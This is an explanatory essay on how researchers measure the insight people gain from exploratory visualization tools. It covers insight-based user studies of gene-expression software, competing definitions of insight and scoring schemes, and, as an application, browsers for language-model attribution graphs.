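# Measuring the insight people gain from exploratory visualization tools

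## Why the benefit of an exploratory tool is hard to measure

An exploratory visualization tool is software for looking through data without a fully specified question. Such tools come from information visualization, the field that studies how interactive pictures of data help people think. The Dynamic HomeFinder, for example, showed homes for sale on a map of the Washington, D.C. area, with sliders that hid every home outside a chosen price or size range. A buyer could use it to find a house she could afford, and she might also notice, without having asked, which neighborhoods were cheap. In *The Value of Information Visualization*, Fekete, van Wijk and colleagues use the HomeFinder to show outsiders what their field is good for, but they concede that this is hard to demonstrate with measurements.

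It is easy to time how long a home buyer takes to find a three-bedroom house under a given price, but much harder to measure what she learns by accident. Biologists have the same difficulty with software for browsing gene activity. More recently, so have AI researchers who build tools for browsing diagrams of what happens inside a language model. The usual user tests may not show whether these tools teach people anything.

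### Exploring data and testing a hypothesis

Someone who tests a hypothesis states it first and then looks at data that could contradict it. For example, a correlation coefficient mostly answers whether American states with more college graduates have higher average incomes. Someone who explores the same table plots it and looks. In Fekete and colleagues' plot, the correlation is clear, but Nevada and Utah lie off the trend. Las Vegas is the likely reason in Nevada's case, but nobody had thought to ask about either state before looking at the data.

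Mark Rubin and Chris Donkin distinguish confirmatory from exploratory tests by timing, in an article discussed in the blog post *Exploratory and confirmatory data analysis* (2022). A confirmatory test is a planned test of a hypothesis that existed beforehand, and an exploratory test is an unplanned test of a hypothesis that came afterwards. The statistician Andrew Gelman dislikes this opposition, and argues in *“Exploratory data analysis” and “confirmatory data analysis” are the same thing* (2025) that graphs and p-values are both ways of checking a model against data. This seems right as far as it goes, since Nevada stands out only to a viewer who expects the points to follow a line. But timing still matters a great deal when evaluating a tool. An evaluator can turn a hypothesis that exists before the session into a question for every participant and prepare an answer key, but she can't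 do this for a hypothesis that a participant will think of twenty minutes in.

Other fields have it easier. Fekete and colleagues point to computer vision, where researchers can collect a library of images, run each new algorithm on it and compare the results precisely. Document search works the same way even with people involved, because the experimenter knows which document they should find. A person who explores may have no particular question, and the questions she does have change as she looks. Fekete and colleagues go further and grant that a person with a specific question is often better off sending a query to a database. If so, a test made up entirely of specific questions examines the tool in the situation where people need it least. (Such a test still catches something. A display that people misread when they look up a single value will hardly help them with anything subtler.)

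Saraiya, North and Duca (2005), in *An Insight-Based Methodology for Evaluating Bioinformatics Visualizations*, gave biologists data on how gene activity changes after a virus infects a cell, with no answer key for judging what they found. One participant noticed that part of the data went up and down in a regular cycle. He searched for genes that behaved the same way at earlier time points, found none, proposed several explanations involving the immune system, and said he would want to run follow-up experiments. The data came from an unpublished experiment in Duca's own laboratory, so there was no published analysis to check his findings against. Nor could anyone have listed in advance everything a biologist might reasonably notice in 1,060 genes, so an evaluator cannot say what share of it he missed.

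*Evaluating Information Visualizations* (Carpendale, 2008) adds obstacles that would remain even with a perfect list. What people learn from a data set depends on how much they already know and how much they care about it. A picture may prompt an idea days or weeks after the session. In a real workplace, where a discovery has many causes, it may be impossible to tell whether the tool was one of them.

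### Two basic approaches

A benchmark task is a question whose answer the evaluator already knows, such as which state has the highest average income or which of two groups of genes is more active. She records whether participants get it right and how long they take. This makes it easy to compare two tools on the same scale, and another laboratory can repeat the test. Saraiya and colleagues describe such experiments as the most common way of validating a visualization. They object that the results hold only for the tasks tested, and that these tasks have to be "overly simplistic and search-like" to be scored definitively.

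The alternative, insight-based evaluation, sets no tasks. Saraiya and colleagues gave each participant a data set, some background on it and a 15-minute tutorial, and asked them to explore until they felt they would learn nothing more. The researchers filmed participants commenting on what they saw and concluded, then picked out every distinct observation (their working definition of an insight) and scored each one, for instance for its importance to biology. This method lets participants decide what to look for but leaves the evaluator to judge the value of what they find.

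Carpendale, following the social scientist Joseph McGrath, treats the choice of evaluation method as a trade-off among precision, realism and generalizability (the extent to which results carry over to other people and situations), since no method delivers all three. Benchmark tasks favor precision, while open-ended sessions are more realistic, although a biologist talking to a camera about data she did not collect is still not working as she ordinarily would.

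### The vocabulary of a user study

Saraiya and colleagues compared five tools on three data sets and measured, among other things, how many insights people reported. In their between-subjects design, each of the thirty participants used one tool on one data set, so there were six people per tool and only two per pairing of tool and data set. With groups that small, one unusually knowledgeable biologist can shift an average, and Saraiya and colleagues advise reading their results as general tendencies.

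In a within-subjects design, every participant uses all the tools, so the experimenter can compare each person's results across tools and differences in skill matter less. But this design doesn't suit exploration well, because a participant who has found a pattern with one tool cannot discover it again with the next. The experimenter therefore needs a second data set of similar difficulty and has to vary the order in which participants use the tools.

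Either design needs a control condition, a comparison case that lacks the thing under test, such as an older program, a plain table, or the same tool minus one feature. Without a control, a long list of findings could simply mean that the data were easy or the participants well informed. Carpendale warns that if the control is an established program, people may know it far better than the new one, and the experiment then measures familiarity. Saraiya and colleagues dealt with this by giving participants only tools they had never used.

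In a think-aloud protocol, participants say what they notice and infer while they work, so the evaluator can hear reasoning that would otherwise stay private. Carpendale notes, however, that most people do not naturally talk this way, some feel awkward, and the session becomes less realistic. A coder then identifies and scores the insights in the recordings, which takes judgment. When a participant says that some genes rise and a minute later names two of them, the coder has to decide whether to count one insight or two.

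Reliability means that repeating a measurement gives the same score. If two coders watch the same tape and one counts 12 insights while the other counts 25, the count is not reliable. Validity means that the score measures what it is meant to measure. Carpendale gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether people are more satisfied with one display than another, but records their errors and completion times. Those measurements may be perfectly repeatable without showing which display people find more satisfying. Similarly, a count of insights could be highly reliable but mostly reflect how talkative people are.

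### Attribution graphs and graph browsers

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a next token through a stack of layers. The two main parts of each layer are attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a bank of artificial neurons that processes the information at each position. Individual neurons are poor units for an explanation because a typical one responds to many unrelated things.

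In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore work with a substitute called a replacement model. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs using a very large set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as mentions of Texas, and a researcher labels a feature mainly by reading the passages of text that activate it.

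The largest substitute that Ameisen and colleagues trained for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of their test prompts, which excluded those on which the original was most confident. To study a single prompt, they correct the substitute by copying over the original's attention patterns and adding "error nodes" that supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. The corrected version gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but it may produce it by a different mechanism, and nobody can interpret the error nodes.

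An attribution graph is a diagram of how the corrected substitute processes one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. Each link has a weight, *A* = *a* × *w*, where *a* is how active the source feature is on this prompt and *w* is how strongly the substitute connects the source to the target. The weights of all the links into a feature add up to the input that determines how active it becomes, so the links describe the substitute exactly. They are still hypotheses about the original model, and researchers check them with interventions, in which they change a feature inside the original model and observe the effect on its output.

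Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. Pruning removes the nodes and links that contribute little to the output. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, it cuts the number of nodes about tenfold while losing 20% of the behavior that the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links often remain, too many to take in at once, so people explore them in interactive graph browsers. A user clicks on a node to see the text that activates it and its links in and out, follows a path, keeps the nodes that seem to matter, and merges those that play the same role into a "supernode".

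Anthropic, the AI company where Ameisen and colleagues work, made the method available to outsiders with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). The release included a browser on the website Neuronpedia. Users can compute a graph, annotate it and run interventions with the open-source library *circuit-tracer*. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler browser for academic use, in which users can also intervene on a whole group of features.

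### What someone might gain from one graph

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) computes the attribution graph of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a capable model completes with "Austin". After filtering, the graph has 1,182 features. A hand-made version on Neuronpedia keeps 21 features in five named groups, while the paper's rule-based method sorts 458 features into eight. Both are defensible simplifications of the same graph, so an evaluator could not mark people down for departing from either one. An experienced person reportedly needs about two hours to read such a graph by hand.

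Someone who spends those two hours might start by finding the strongest link into "Austin". Every link has a weight, so this benchmark task has one right answer for this graph, and an evaluator can time it and score it as right or wrong. But a participant could also get it right by sorting a column of numbers, with no idea of what the model is doing.

She might hypothesize that the model first works out "Texas" and then uses it to reach "Austin". No single link shows this, so she has to notice that several features concern Texas, group them, and see that the group lies between Dallas and the answer. Her hypothesis is also a claim about the original model, and it could be wrong. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested it on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the word "Fact:" in front of the prompt. When they suppressed the Texas features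 and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They also concluded that the two-step route coexists with a "shortcut", so a participant who reports only the Texas step has found only part of the mechanism. To score her, an evaluator needs a record of what she claimed, a judgment of how much it explains, and an intervention to check it. The evaluator also needs a control condition, since anyone who knows some American geography could guess the Texas step without opening the graph.

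Or she might come away feeling that the model now makes sense. The way to find out is to ask her. Saraiya and colleagues asked participants every 10 to 15 minutes to estimate what percentage of the total potential insight they had obtained so far. Lindsey and colleagues also relied on their own sense of what was satisfying when they estimated that their graphs give them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they try. A person can feel that the model makes sense after misreading the graph, or feel less sure than before after reading it carefully and finding the shortcut. Finding the link, forming the hypothesis and feeling that the model makes sense need different measures.

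## What counts as an insight

Researchers in information visualization have not agreed on a definition of insight. Battle and Ottley (2023), in *What Exactly is an Insight?*, reviewed 41 papers and found that they use the word for remarks people make, statistical facts about the data, hypotheses, and links between a finding and what the person already knew. The definition determines what an evaluator records. A biologist who makes forty small remarks in an hour would score very well if each remark counts as an insight, but might have no insights under another definition.

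### One observation at a time

Saraiya and colleagues needed a definition of insight that would let them count insights. In a pilot study, five people explored gene data with commercial software and made remarks so quickly that the researchers decided to videotape all later sessions. The researchers defined an insight as a single observation that a participant makes about the data, "a unit of discovery", and said that in a think-aloud session a coder can recognize one as "any data observation that the user mentions".

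These two phrases don't quite match, since people can mention things they have not discovered. A participant might read out a value just to check that she is looking at the right row. In practice coders rely on the phrase about mentions, because they can't hear whether a remark reflects a discovery. So the evaluator's list includes trivial and mistaken statements too, each with its time and separate scores for importance and correctness. Saraiya and colleagues admit that their definition is "not comprehensive" and only approximates what people learn.

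Some researchers who build software that recommends charts define an insight as a data fact, such as a correlation between two columns of a table, whether or not a person states it. Battle and Ottley see the appeal of this definition, because a program can test every pair of columns and a researcher can check each result against the data. But the program would produce insights even if nobody looked at the screen, so counting them can't show what a user understood.

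### Complex, deep, qualitative, unexpected and relevant

Chris North, who co-wrote the 2005 study, described insight in much more demanding terms a year later. *Toward measuring visualization insight* (North, 2006) starts from the claim that the purpose of visualization is insight and infers that an evaluation should find out how well a visualization generates it. *Defining Insight for Visual Analytics* (Chang, Ziemkiewicz and colleagues, 2009) quotes his list of qualities (complex, deep, qualitative, unexpected and relevant) alongside the 2005 definition, which is hard to reconcile with it.

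Applied literally, North's list would exclude most of the transcript of an ordinary session. Saraiya and colleagues give the example "Gene A is high in experiment B", which concerns a single value and is neither complex nor deep. They contrast it with the finding that deleting one gene from a virus causes a major change in genes related to cytokines (proteins that carry signals between immune cells). This finding draws on much more of the data and would interest a biologist. An evaluator who followed the list would keep a few large findings and judge each on all five qualities. She would also have to decide whether an insight can lack one of them, and she would need some record of what the participant expected to judge whether a finding was unexpected.

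Some people who use visualization at work count a finding as an insight even if it only confirms what they suspected. Law, Endert and Stasko (2020), in *What are Data Insights to Professional Visualization Users?*, asked 23 users of programs such as Tableau and Power BI to recall a finding they considered insightful and to explain what made it so. Seven described findings that went against expectations, such as a company's discovery that people were using its equipment at night and on weekends. Six described findings that confirmed a hunch, and two interviewees thought confirmations were the more common kind.

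Nine people described an insight as a finding that someone could act on. This was the most common quality mentioned, and it is not on North's list. Seven said they had to ask a subject expert whether a finding was insightful, and five stressed the need to validate it. Three described something like a sudden realization, and another three said that an insight connects a piece of information with its context. These numbers count only people who raised a theme in conversation, and more might have agreed if asked directly. All 23 prepared reports for other people, which may be why action came up so often. To apply their standard, an evaluator would need to record whether anyone checked the finding or acted on it, probably well after the session had ended.

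### A sudden realization or a gradual gain

Chang and colleagues think visualization researchers use "insight" to mean two things. In cognitive science, an insight is the moment when someone suddenly goes from not knowing how to solve a problem to knowing how. In a typical laboratory problem, people look for a word that forms a compound with each of "boot", "summer" and "ground". They can find "camp" by testing candidates one at a time, but about half the time they report that the answer came suddenly after several failed attempts. Brain recordings show a sharp burst of activity in the right temporal lobe when this happens, whereas ordinary problem solving involves continuous activity, mostly on the left.

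Chang and colleagues call this *spontaneous insight* and contrast it with *knowledge-building insight*, which is any advance in knowledge or new piece of information. Visualization researchers usually mean knowledge-building insight, and their papers often use "insight" where "knowledge" would mean the same thing. A person *has* a spontaneous insight, which is an event, but *gains* knowledge-building insight as if it were a substance.

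Chang and colleagues propose detecting the moment of spontaneous insight from brain activity, using scalp electrodes or a scanner. For knowledge-building insight, they recommend user studies that measure how much knowledge a person gains, though they don't give a unit for it. A think-aloud protocol seems poorly suited to detecting spontaneous insight, because participants in a filmed session have to concentrate and narrate at the same time. People who solve a problem suddenly often can't describe the thinking that led to the solution, and focused effort often prevents this kind of insight, which tends to come when people relax.

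Chang and colleagues also suggest that knowledge makes a sudden realization more likely. They draw a curve in which the likelihood stays low while the user knows little, then climbs steeply and levels off. If the curve is right, an evaluator could measure a user's knowledge to roughly estimate the chance of a later realization. But they offer the curve as a hypothesis and give no measurements to support it.

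Yi, Kang and colleagues (2008), in *Understanding and Characterizing Insights*, asked how people gain insights rather than what an insight is. According to Chang and colleagues' summary of that survey, four intertwined processes can lead to an insight: providing an overview, adjusting, detecting patterns, and matching a mental model. An evaluator who took this approach would record what participants do as well as what they conclude, such as whether they looked over the whole data set before focusing on one part. Yi and colleagues also hold that insights can prompt further insights, and Law and colleagues give the example of a good question the analyst had not thought of before.

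### A link between the data and prior knowledge

Battle and Ottley (2022) make the most ambitious attempt to combine these ideas in *What Do We Mean When We Say "Insight"?*. They distinguish analytic knowledge, which a person can derive from the data set, from domain knowledge, which is context that nobody could infer from it. For example, a table of a city's reported crimes can show whether they are rising, but not why. They define an insight as a link between the two kinds of knowledge. New links can attach to older ones, so a large insight may contain several smaller ones. They represent these links as a *knowledge graph*, a network in which nodes stand for things or ideas and edges for the relations between them.

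A political science researcher interviewed by Law and colleagues, for example, found no relationship between where the United States and China spent aid money in Africa. The researcher also knew that American aid is mostly disaster relief while China pays for infrastructure. Together, this analytic knowledge and domain knowledge suggested that the two countries were not competing. An evaluator would have to record the finding, the background knowledge, and the connection the researcher made between them.

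*What Do We Mean When We Say “Insight”?* (2024), a later version that Battle and Ottley presented at IEEE VIS, comes with Pyxis, a JavaScript toolkit for specifying such structures. A common format should make records from different studies easier to compare. But someone still has to work out which background knowledge a participant was using, and the participant may never have said it aloud. In their 2023 review, Battle and Ottley call linked knowledge the most comprehensive conception of insight, but concede that the field lacks the formal structures to put it into practice.

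### Hard cases

Some remarks that any coder is likely to meet count as insights under one definition but not another. In the table below, "gradual gain" means knowledge-building insight. Most of the entries follow from the wording of the definitions rather than from a coding manual, and another reader might fill in a few cells differently.

| Remark | Single observation | North's five qualities | Sudden realization | Gradual gain | Linked knowledge |
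|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial reading of one value | Yes | No | No | If new to the user | Only with a link to background |
| False observation | Yes, marked as wrong | Possibly | No | No | No |
| Fact the user already knew | Yes, if mentioned | No | No | Only as confirmation | Only if the data add something |
| Three findings in one sentence | Counts as three | Perhaps one | At most one | No fixed unit | One or several |
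| Good question, no answer | Only the observation behind it | Possibly | No | Not yet | Possibly |
| How the chart works | No | Unclear | Yes, if sudden | Yes | No |

False observations are hard to classify because the people who make them may feel they have discovered something. Two of Saraiya and colleagues' participants reported incorrect findings, possibly because they had read a color scale backward. It seems right to keep such remarks in the record, as Saraiya and colleagues did, because they are evidence that a display misleads people. But they shouldn't count in the tool's favor.

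Facts the user already knew distort an insight count more, because the coder usually can't spot them. An expert who names familiar patterns will be credited with insights without learning much. Before participants started, Saraiya and colleagues asked them which questions they would want to ask of such data. A coder can then separate answers to those questions from unexpected findings, but the questions don't show what participants already believed.

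When one sentence contains several findings, the coder has to decide whether to count them as one insight or several. In *To Score or Not to Score?*, Smuc, Mayr and colleagues (2009) tested charts of police assignments. One participant said that the number of assignments rises to a peak in the late morning, calms down by noon and peaks again in the late afternoon. Smuc and colleagues give this as an example of an insight into a daily cycle, but a coder could just as well split it into three observations.

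In *Visualizations at first sight*, Smuc, Mayr and colleagues ask whether someone gains a new insight when they detect a pattern, identify a script for analyzing the data, or complete their mental model of the data. They could not settle this, and for that study they chose the smallest unit, a single observation. Counting such small units raises everyone's total, but probably most for people who list the parts of a pattern and least for those who name the whole.

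The definitions perhaps handle good questions worst. Two participants in the 2005 study noticed that two patterns of gene activity ran in opposite directions. They asked whether the transcription factors of these genes (proteins that help switch genes on and off) were inhibiting or stimulating each other. The opposite patterns count as an observation. The question is arguably worth more, and Saraiya and colleagues credit it as an example of an insight that leads to a new hypothesis. But a question that didn't come from a definite observation would get no credit, even if it led to useful research. Liu and Heer's scheme, included in Battle and Ottley's review, has separate categories for questions, things the analyst recalls, and remarks about the interface. This seems better, since an evaluator can leave a category out of the total later but can't recover remarks that nobody wrote down.

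### Learning to read the chart

Smuc and colleagues directly studied remarks about how a chart works. While designing charts for consultants who plan staffing, they showed two unfamiliar designs to two experts and three people with some background in data analysis, without training them first. One design, the Multi Scale Plot, looks like a calendar in which color shows how busy each period was. The other, the Cycle Plot, splits a day into hours and draws a small line within each hour to show how that hour changed from week to week.

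Smuc and colleagues call participants' remarks about police work "data insights" and their remarks about the picture "tool insights." In one data insight, a participant noticed that assignments fell to a minimum at 6 a.m. and attributed this to the change of shift. One tool insight was "The more green, the fewer assignments; the more blue, the more assignments." Tool insights often came just before related data insights, as one would expect, since people need to know what the colors mean before they can say much about busy days.

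Participants gained more data insights from the Multi Scale Plot, but nearly the same number of tool insights from both charts. All of them recognized the calendar at once, while most had trouble understanding the Cycle Plot. If an evaluator added the two kinds together, the difference between the charts would look smaller than it was. She might even reward a confusing design because it gives people more to figure out. Tool insights are still worth recording in a separate list, because they help explain why someone found little in the data. With only five participants, the counts are weak evidence, but the reason for keeping separate lists doesn't depend on them.

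Smuc and colleagues wanted a definition that covered both kinds, so they described insight as the understanding a person gains from using a visualization tool, "a gradual process towards discovering new knowledge". To record it, they drew a timeline for a participant, with arrows from earlier insights and prior knowledge to the later insights that built on them. Unlike a count, this diagram shows how a finding came about. It also takes a lot of work, because the evaluator has to draw a separate one for each person.

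### Does a count of observations measure insight?

The case for counting rests on four premises:

1. Exploratory tools exist to give people insight, so an evaluation should measure insight.
2. Each distinct observation about the data is one unit of insight.
3. People who think aloud mention their observations, and coders can pick them out.
4. Among similar people with the same data, those who report more units have gained more insight.

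It follows that if people report more observations with one tool than with another, the first tool gives more insight.

The premise about purpose is the easiest to accept. North states it conditionally, and Law and colleagues' report writers show that it isn't true of every use of charts, but it seems safe enough for a tool that people use to explore.

Researchers can define each observation as a unit of insight, but their conclusions are then about observations. A reader who understands "insight" in North's sense, or as a flash of realization, will believe that the researchers found something they did not look for.

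There are empirical reasons to doubt the premise about thinking aloud. Battle and Ottley cite Gomez and colleagues, who observed that users may report only insights that seem relevant to the study. In the 2005 experiment, Saraiya and colleagues noticed that novices needed more prompting to comment and were less confident about reporting what they found. An insight count therefore partly reflects how willing people are to speak. Randomly assigning people to tools helps if the groups are large, but not if one tool makes people more talkative.

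Most of the dispute is about whether insight can be measured by counting observations. Suppose one participant reads ten values off a heat map while another notices the effect of the missing viral gene on cytokines. The first participant would score ten and the second would score one, even though the second has probably understood more. A tool that makes single values easy to read would then score higher than one that helps people see how the data fit together.

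Insights can be weighted by their value instead of simply counted. Saraiya and colleagues had an expert score the domain value of each insight from 1 to 5, with 1 or 2 points for trivial observations and 4 or 5 for those that confirm, deny or create a hypothesis. This helps, but they added up the scores, so five trivial remarks at one point each are worth as much as one hypothesis at five, and the ten values from the heat map would still outscore a single hypothesis. Averaging would avoid this, but it would penalize participants for saying small things aloud on the way to a large one, which is what they are supposed to do in a think-aloud study. It may be better to report the number of high-value insights separately.

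Domain value is also a rating of the statement, not of how much the person learned. A biologist who recites a well-known effect she sees in the data could get a high score for something she learned years ago. The quality scores may also overlap. When Smuc and colleagues applied the scheme, deep insights tended to get a high domain value as well, and they found no study of how far the categories duplicate each other. If a tool scores higher than another on two categories, those scores may not be separate pieces of evidence.

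So insights can be added up only roughly, even with quality scores. It is reasonable to use counts to compare how much people notice and report with two tools, provided that the people and the data are similar. Smuc and colleagues similarly found counts useful for comparing tools or groups of users, but too superficial to guide a redesign. To claim that participants learned something, an evaluator also needs to know what they believed before they opened the tool. She could ask them to write down what they expect to find, but they might then spend the session looking for it.

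## How insights are counted and scored

In their 2005 study of software for browsing gene activity, Saraiya and colleagues combined the established methods of controlled experiments and usability tests. They assigned people to tools at random and applied the same measures to everyone, as in an experiment. They also filmed people thinking aloud and noted where the software gave them trouble, as in a usability test.

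### From the tutorial to the videotape

Every participant had at least a bachelor's degree in a biological field and knew about microarrays, chips that measure the activity of many genes at once. The session began with the background on the data and the short tutorial. In the pilot study, people had practiced on a made-up table of ten genes, but this took so long that they were tired by the time they reached the real data. In the main study, participants therefore learned the tool on the data they would analyze.

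Between them, they then listed 31 different questions they would normally ask of such data. Almost everyone wanted to know how gene activity changed between conditions and whether the changes were statistically significant.

During the open-ended exploration that followed, participants could ask the experimenter how a feature worked. They decided when to stop, so session length is also a result. It is ambiguous, because a short session can mean that the tool showed everything quickly or that the user lost patience. People who examined lupus data with one of the programs gave up within 20 minutes and complained that the analysis was very difficult.

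From the tapes, the researchers later recorded eight characteristics of each insight.

### The eight characteristics

The *observation* is the finding itself. The *time* is how long the participant took to reach it, not counting the tutorial. Researchers use these times to calculate the average time to a first insight and to plot how insights accumulate. If the curve rises early and then flattens, the tool is probably easy to learn but soon has little new to reveal.

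*Domain value* is the 1-to-5 score for an insight's importance to biology. Insights about a particular biological process get 3, trivial observations score lower, and insights that bear on a hypothesis score higher. The scorer has to be a biologist who knows what the data show. Few people qualify, and the scorer can't also be a participant.

Coders separately note whether an insight led the participant to a new *hypothesis* and a direction for research. Saraiya and colleagues consider these insights the most important because they can shape the next experiment. A new hypothesis also receives a high domain value, so it improves a tool's results on two measures.

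An insight is *directed* if it answers one of the questions the participant listed at the start, and *unexpected* if the participant wasn't looking for it. The classification depends heavily on how participants phrase their questions. Almost everyone asked how gene activity changes between conditions, which covers most of what the data could show. A participant who asks only about a single gene will have many more unexpected insights.

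A biologist and a visualization expert judge *correctness* together, because a false statement can come from misreading the display. They can check whether a gene's activity rose by looking at the numbers, but a participant's explanation of why it rose is much harder to check, especially if the experiment is new.

The *breadth or depth* of an insight is how general or detailed it is. For example, a remark that gene activity varies more and more over time is broad, while a remark that one gene rises and falls in the same pattern as another, but later, is deep. Nearly all the comments were broad, so the researchers did not analyze this characteristic in detail.

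Finally, each insight belongs to a *category*: an overview of gene activity, a pattern, a group of genes, or details about specific genes. The researchers found these categories by sorting the insights from the pilot study.

### Scoring three remarks

The table applies the scheme to three findings that participants reported. Saraiya and colleagues assigned the categories. The other entries are estimates based on their guidelines, and their expert may have scored the remarks differently. Time and correctness are missing because a coder would need the tape and the data to fill them in.

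| Characteristic | Many genes are more active at time points 4 and 8, but many are less active at 6 | Most genes are more active in lupus patients, but some are less active | About 5% of the genes that are high at 1.5 hours are high again at 12 hours, in a regular cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct observations | 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Domain value | 2 | 2 or 3 | 3, or more with a hypothesis |
| New hypothesis | No | No | Arguable |
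| Directed or unexpected | Directed | Directed | Unexpected, unless he had asked about cycles |
| Breadth or depth | Breadth | Breadth | Depth |
| Category | Overview | Pattern | Details |

The remark about the cycle is the hardest to score. The participant then looked up what some of these genes do, to see whether they could be responsible for the cycle. If the coder counts that search as part of the insight, the participant has the beginnings of a hypothesis and might get a 4, but a 3 seems more likely if the coder scores only the remark. The category is debatable too, since a regular cycle is surely a pattern.

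One reason to count the lupus remark as a single observation is that participants probably would not have mentioned the genes that are less active in patients without first seeing that most genes were more active. The less active genes could still count as a separate observation, since participants found them interesting and wanted to know what they do.

### How the five tools compared

Three of the tools were free. Clusterview draws a heat map, a grid in which each row is a gene, each column is a condition, and each cell's color shows how active the gene is. TimeSearcher plots each gene as a line, and users draw boxes on the chart to find lines that pass through them. HCE, the Hierarchical Clustering Explorer, rearranges a heat map so that similar genes and similar conditions are next to each other. The other two, Spotfire and GeneSpring, were commercial packages with many linked displays.

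Participants used these tools on three data sets. One covered gene activity at five time points after a flu infection, another covered the effects of three flu strains on 861 genes, and the third covered 170 genes in 48 people with lupus and 42 healthy people.

Spotfire users reported the most insights. Their insights also had a significantly higher total domain value than those of GeneSpring users (p < 0.05, meaning a gap this large would appear less than one time in twenty if the tools were equally good). Clusterview users reached their first insight fastest, and GeneSpring users took the longest.

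GeneSpring's poor result is surprising because, with suitable data, it could have addressed all 31 of the participants' questions, compared with 27 for Spotfire and between 11 and 15 for the free tools. Most of its users were so busy learning the software that they had trouble getting beyond simple insights, and two of the six gave up after spending 45 minutes getting familiar with it. The open-ended sessions revealed this problem, which may affect only beginners. Someone comparing only the tools' features would have missed it and picked GeneSpring.

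The best tool also depended on the data. TimeSearcher users had more than twice as many insights with the time series as with either of the other data sets. HCE users had the fewest insights overall, but HCE was the best tool for the virus data, where its users also had five unexpected insights.

HCE did badly on the other two data sets because it moves similar columns next to each other, which can put time points out of order or mix patients with healthy people. Users could turn this feature off, but the tutorial did not say so, and none of the four people affected asked. HCE's low average is therefore partly due to this omission. The only incorrect findings in the study also came from HCE users, and the rearranged columns may have confused them.

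Few insights led to hypotheses. Spotfire users produced three, one for each data set, and Clusterview users produced two. Saraiya and colleagues care most about this outcome, but there were too few hypotheses to rank the tools by it.

### What thirty participants can show

The comparison between whole tools has the best support. It compares six users of each tool, and each group worked on the same mix of data sets. There are 924 ways to assign twelve people to two tools, six to each, so if every Spotfire user had outscored every GeneSpring user, luck in the assignment would be a very poor explanation.

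Saraiya and colleagues compared five tools, which form ten pairs, on five main measures. Testing every pair on every measure would take 50 tests, and at the 0.05 level about two or three of them would look significant by chance even if the tools did not differ. The difference in domain value between Spotfire and GeneSpring is therefore only suggestive. The finding that GeneSpring users were slow to start is more convincing, because it was significant at the 0.01 level and matches the users' complaints.

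Claims about which data suit a tool rest on fewer people. Two participants used HCE on the virus data and four used it on the other data sets. Even if both had outscored all four of the others, this would happen by luck one time in 15, because there are 15 ways to pick two people out of six. The reported significance level for the difference in insight value, p < 0.01, therefore depends on an assumption about how scores vary from person to person, and two people are too few to check it. The result is still believable because the rearranged columns explain it.

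A comparison of two tools on a single data set has only two people per tool, so it is little better than anecdotal evidence. People with the same tool and data reported very similar insights, which strengthens the evidence somewhat. But most of these insights were about overall trends, which different people would be expected to notice. The agreement may not extend to rarer and more valuable findings.

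Saraiya and colleagues found no significant difference among domain experts, novices and software developers in the number of insights or their total value, though they had expected biologists with more expertise to gain more than novices. They attribute this to the tools, which showed numerical patterns but did not link them well to biological knowledge, so the experts had little opportunity to use what they knew.

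This explanation is plausible, but the scoring could also explain the result. If most of the remarks describe trends that anyone can see in a heat map, an expert will not score much higher than a novice, even if she understands the trends better. The groups may also have been too small to reveal a moderate difference. If the study were repeated with a tool that links genes to published research, and experts then outscored novices, that would support the original explanation.

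### Short sessions and other people's data

Saraiya and colleagues acknowledge that their sessions were not much like real research. Most participants spent less than two hours on an analysis that would take a biologist days, weeks or months. They had not collected the data and knew only the background the researchers gave them, so their hypotheses were speculative. They also had less reason to be careful than if the experiment had been their own. The researchers thought motivation affected the number and value of insights more than professional background did.

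The method also takes a lot of work, because someone has to watch all the tapes. The researchers suggested that participants could report their insights themselves. Rester, Pohl and colleagues, in *Evaluating an InfoVis Technique Using Insight Reports*, tried this with 32 computer science students, who explored data about young women in therapy for anorexia. The students stood in for psychotherapists, who had too little time to take part. They typed each finding into a web form and rated their confidence in it as low, medium or high.

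Participants used three methods for about an hour each: printed statistical charts, printed results from machine-learning programs, and an interactive display called Gravi++. In Gravi++, icons for questions surround the icons for patients, and each patient's answers determine how strongly each question pulls on her icon. The icons of patients who gave similar answers therefore end up close together.

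The students wrote 876 reports. They were supposed to write a new report for every insight, but many reports contained several, and the researchers split them into 2,166 insights:

| Method | Reports | Insights | Insights per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical charts | 375 | 846 | 2.3 |
| Gravi++ | 235 | 711 | 3.0 |
| Machine learning | 266 | 609 | 2.3 |

Self-reporting saves the evaluator from watching videotape, but someone still has to decide where one insight ends and the next begins. That decision can change the ranking of the tools, since Gravi++ comes last by number of reports but second by number of insights. Rester and colleagues found that the counts differed significantly between methods, but their test assumes the reports are independent. 32 people wrote all the reports, so a few prolific writers could account for much of a difference.

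The researchers also gave up on scoring correctness, because students sometimes reached contradictory conclusions with different methods, and each conclusion looked reasonable given the method. They rated plausibility on a three-step scale instead. This seems sensible in psychotherapy, where even the definition of mental health is controversial. But a plausible finding can still be wrong, so a high plausibility score is weaker evidence than a high correctness score that a student learned something true.

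### Following analysts for weeks or months

A short session is no more realistic when participants report their own insights, so the 2005 paper recommends following researchers as they analyze their own results for the first time, preferably through several rounds of experiments, and recording every finding. In *An Insight-Based Longitudinal Study of Visual Analytics*, Saraiya, North and colleagues (2006) took up the idea of a longer study and tried to capture the whole analysis of a biological data set, from the raw data to the insights the analysts wanted.

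A longer study can show what happens to an insight after someone reports it. A biologist might notice an odd group of genes in the first week, look them up in the second, and decide in the third that the grouping is a measurement error. An evaluator who saw only a two-hour session might give the group a high score as an unexpected insight, because the session would end before the biologist found the error. A longer study can also show a dull observation becoming important once the biologist has read more.

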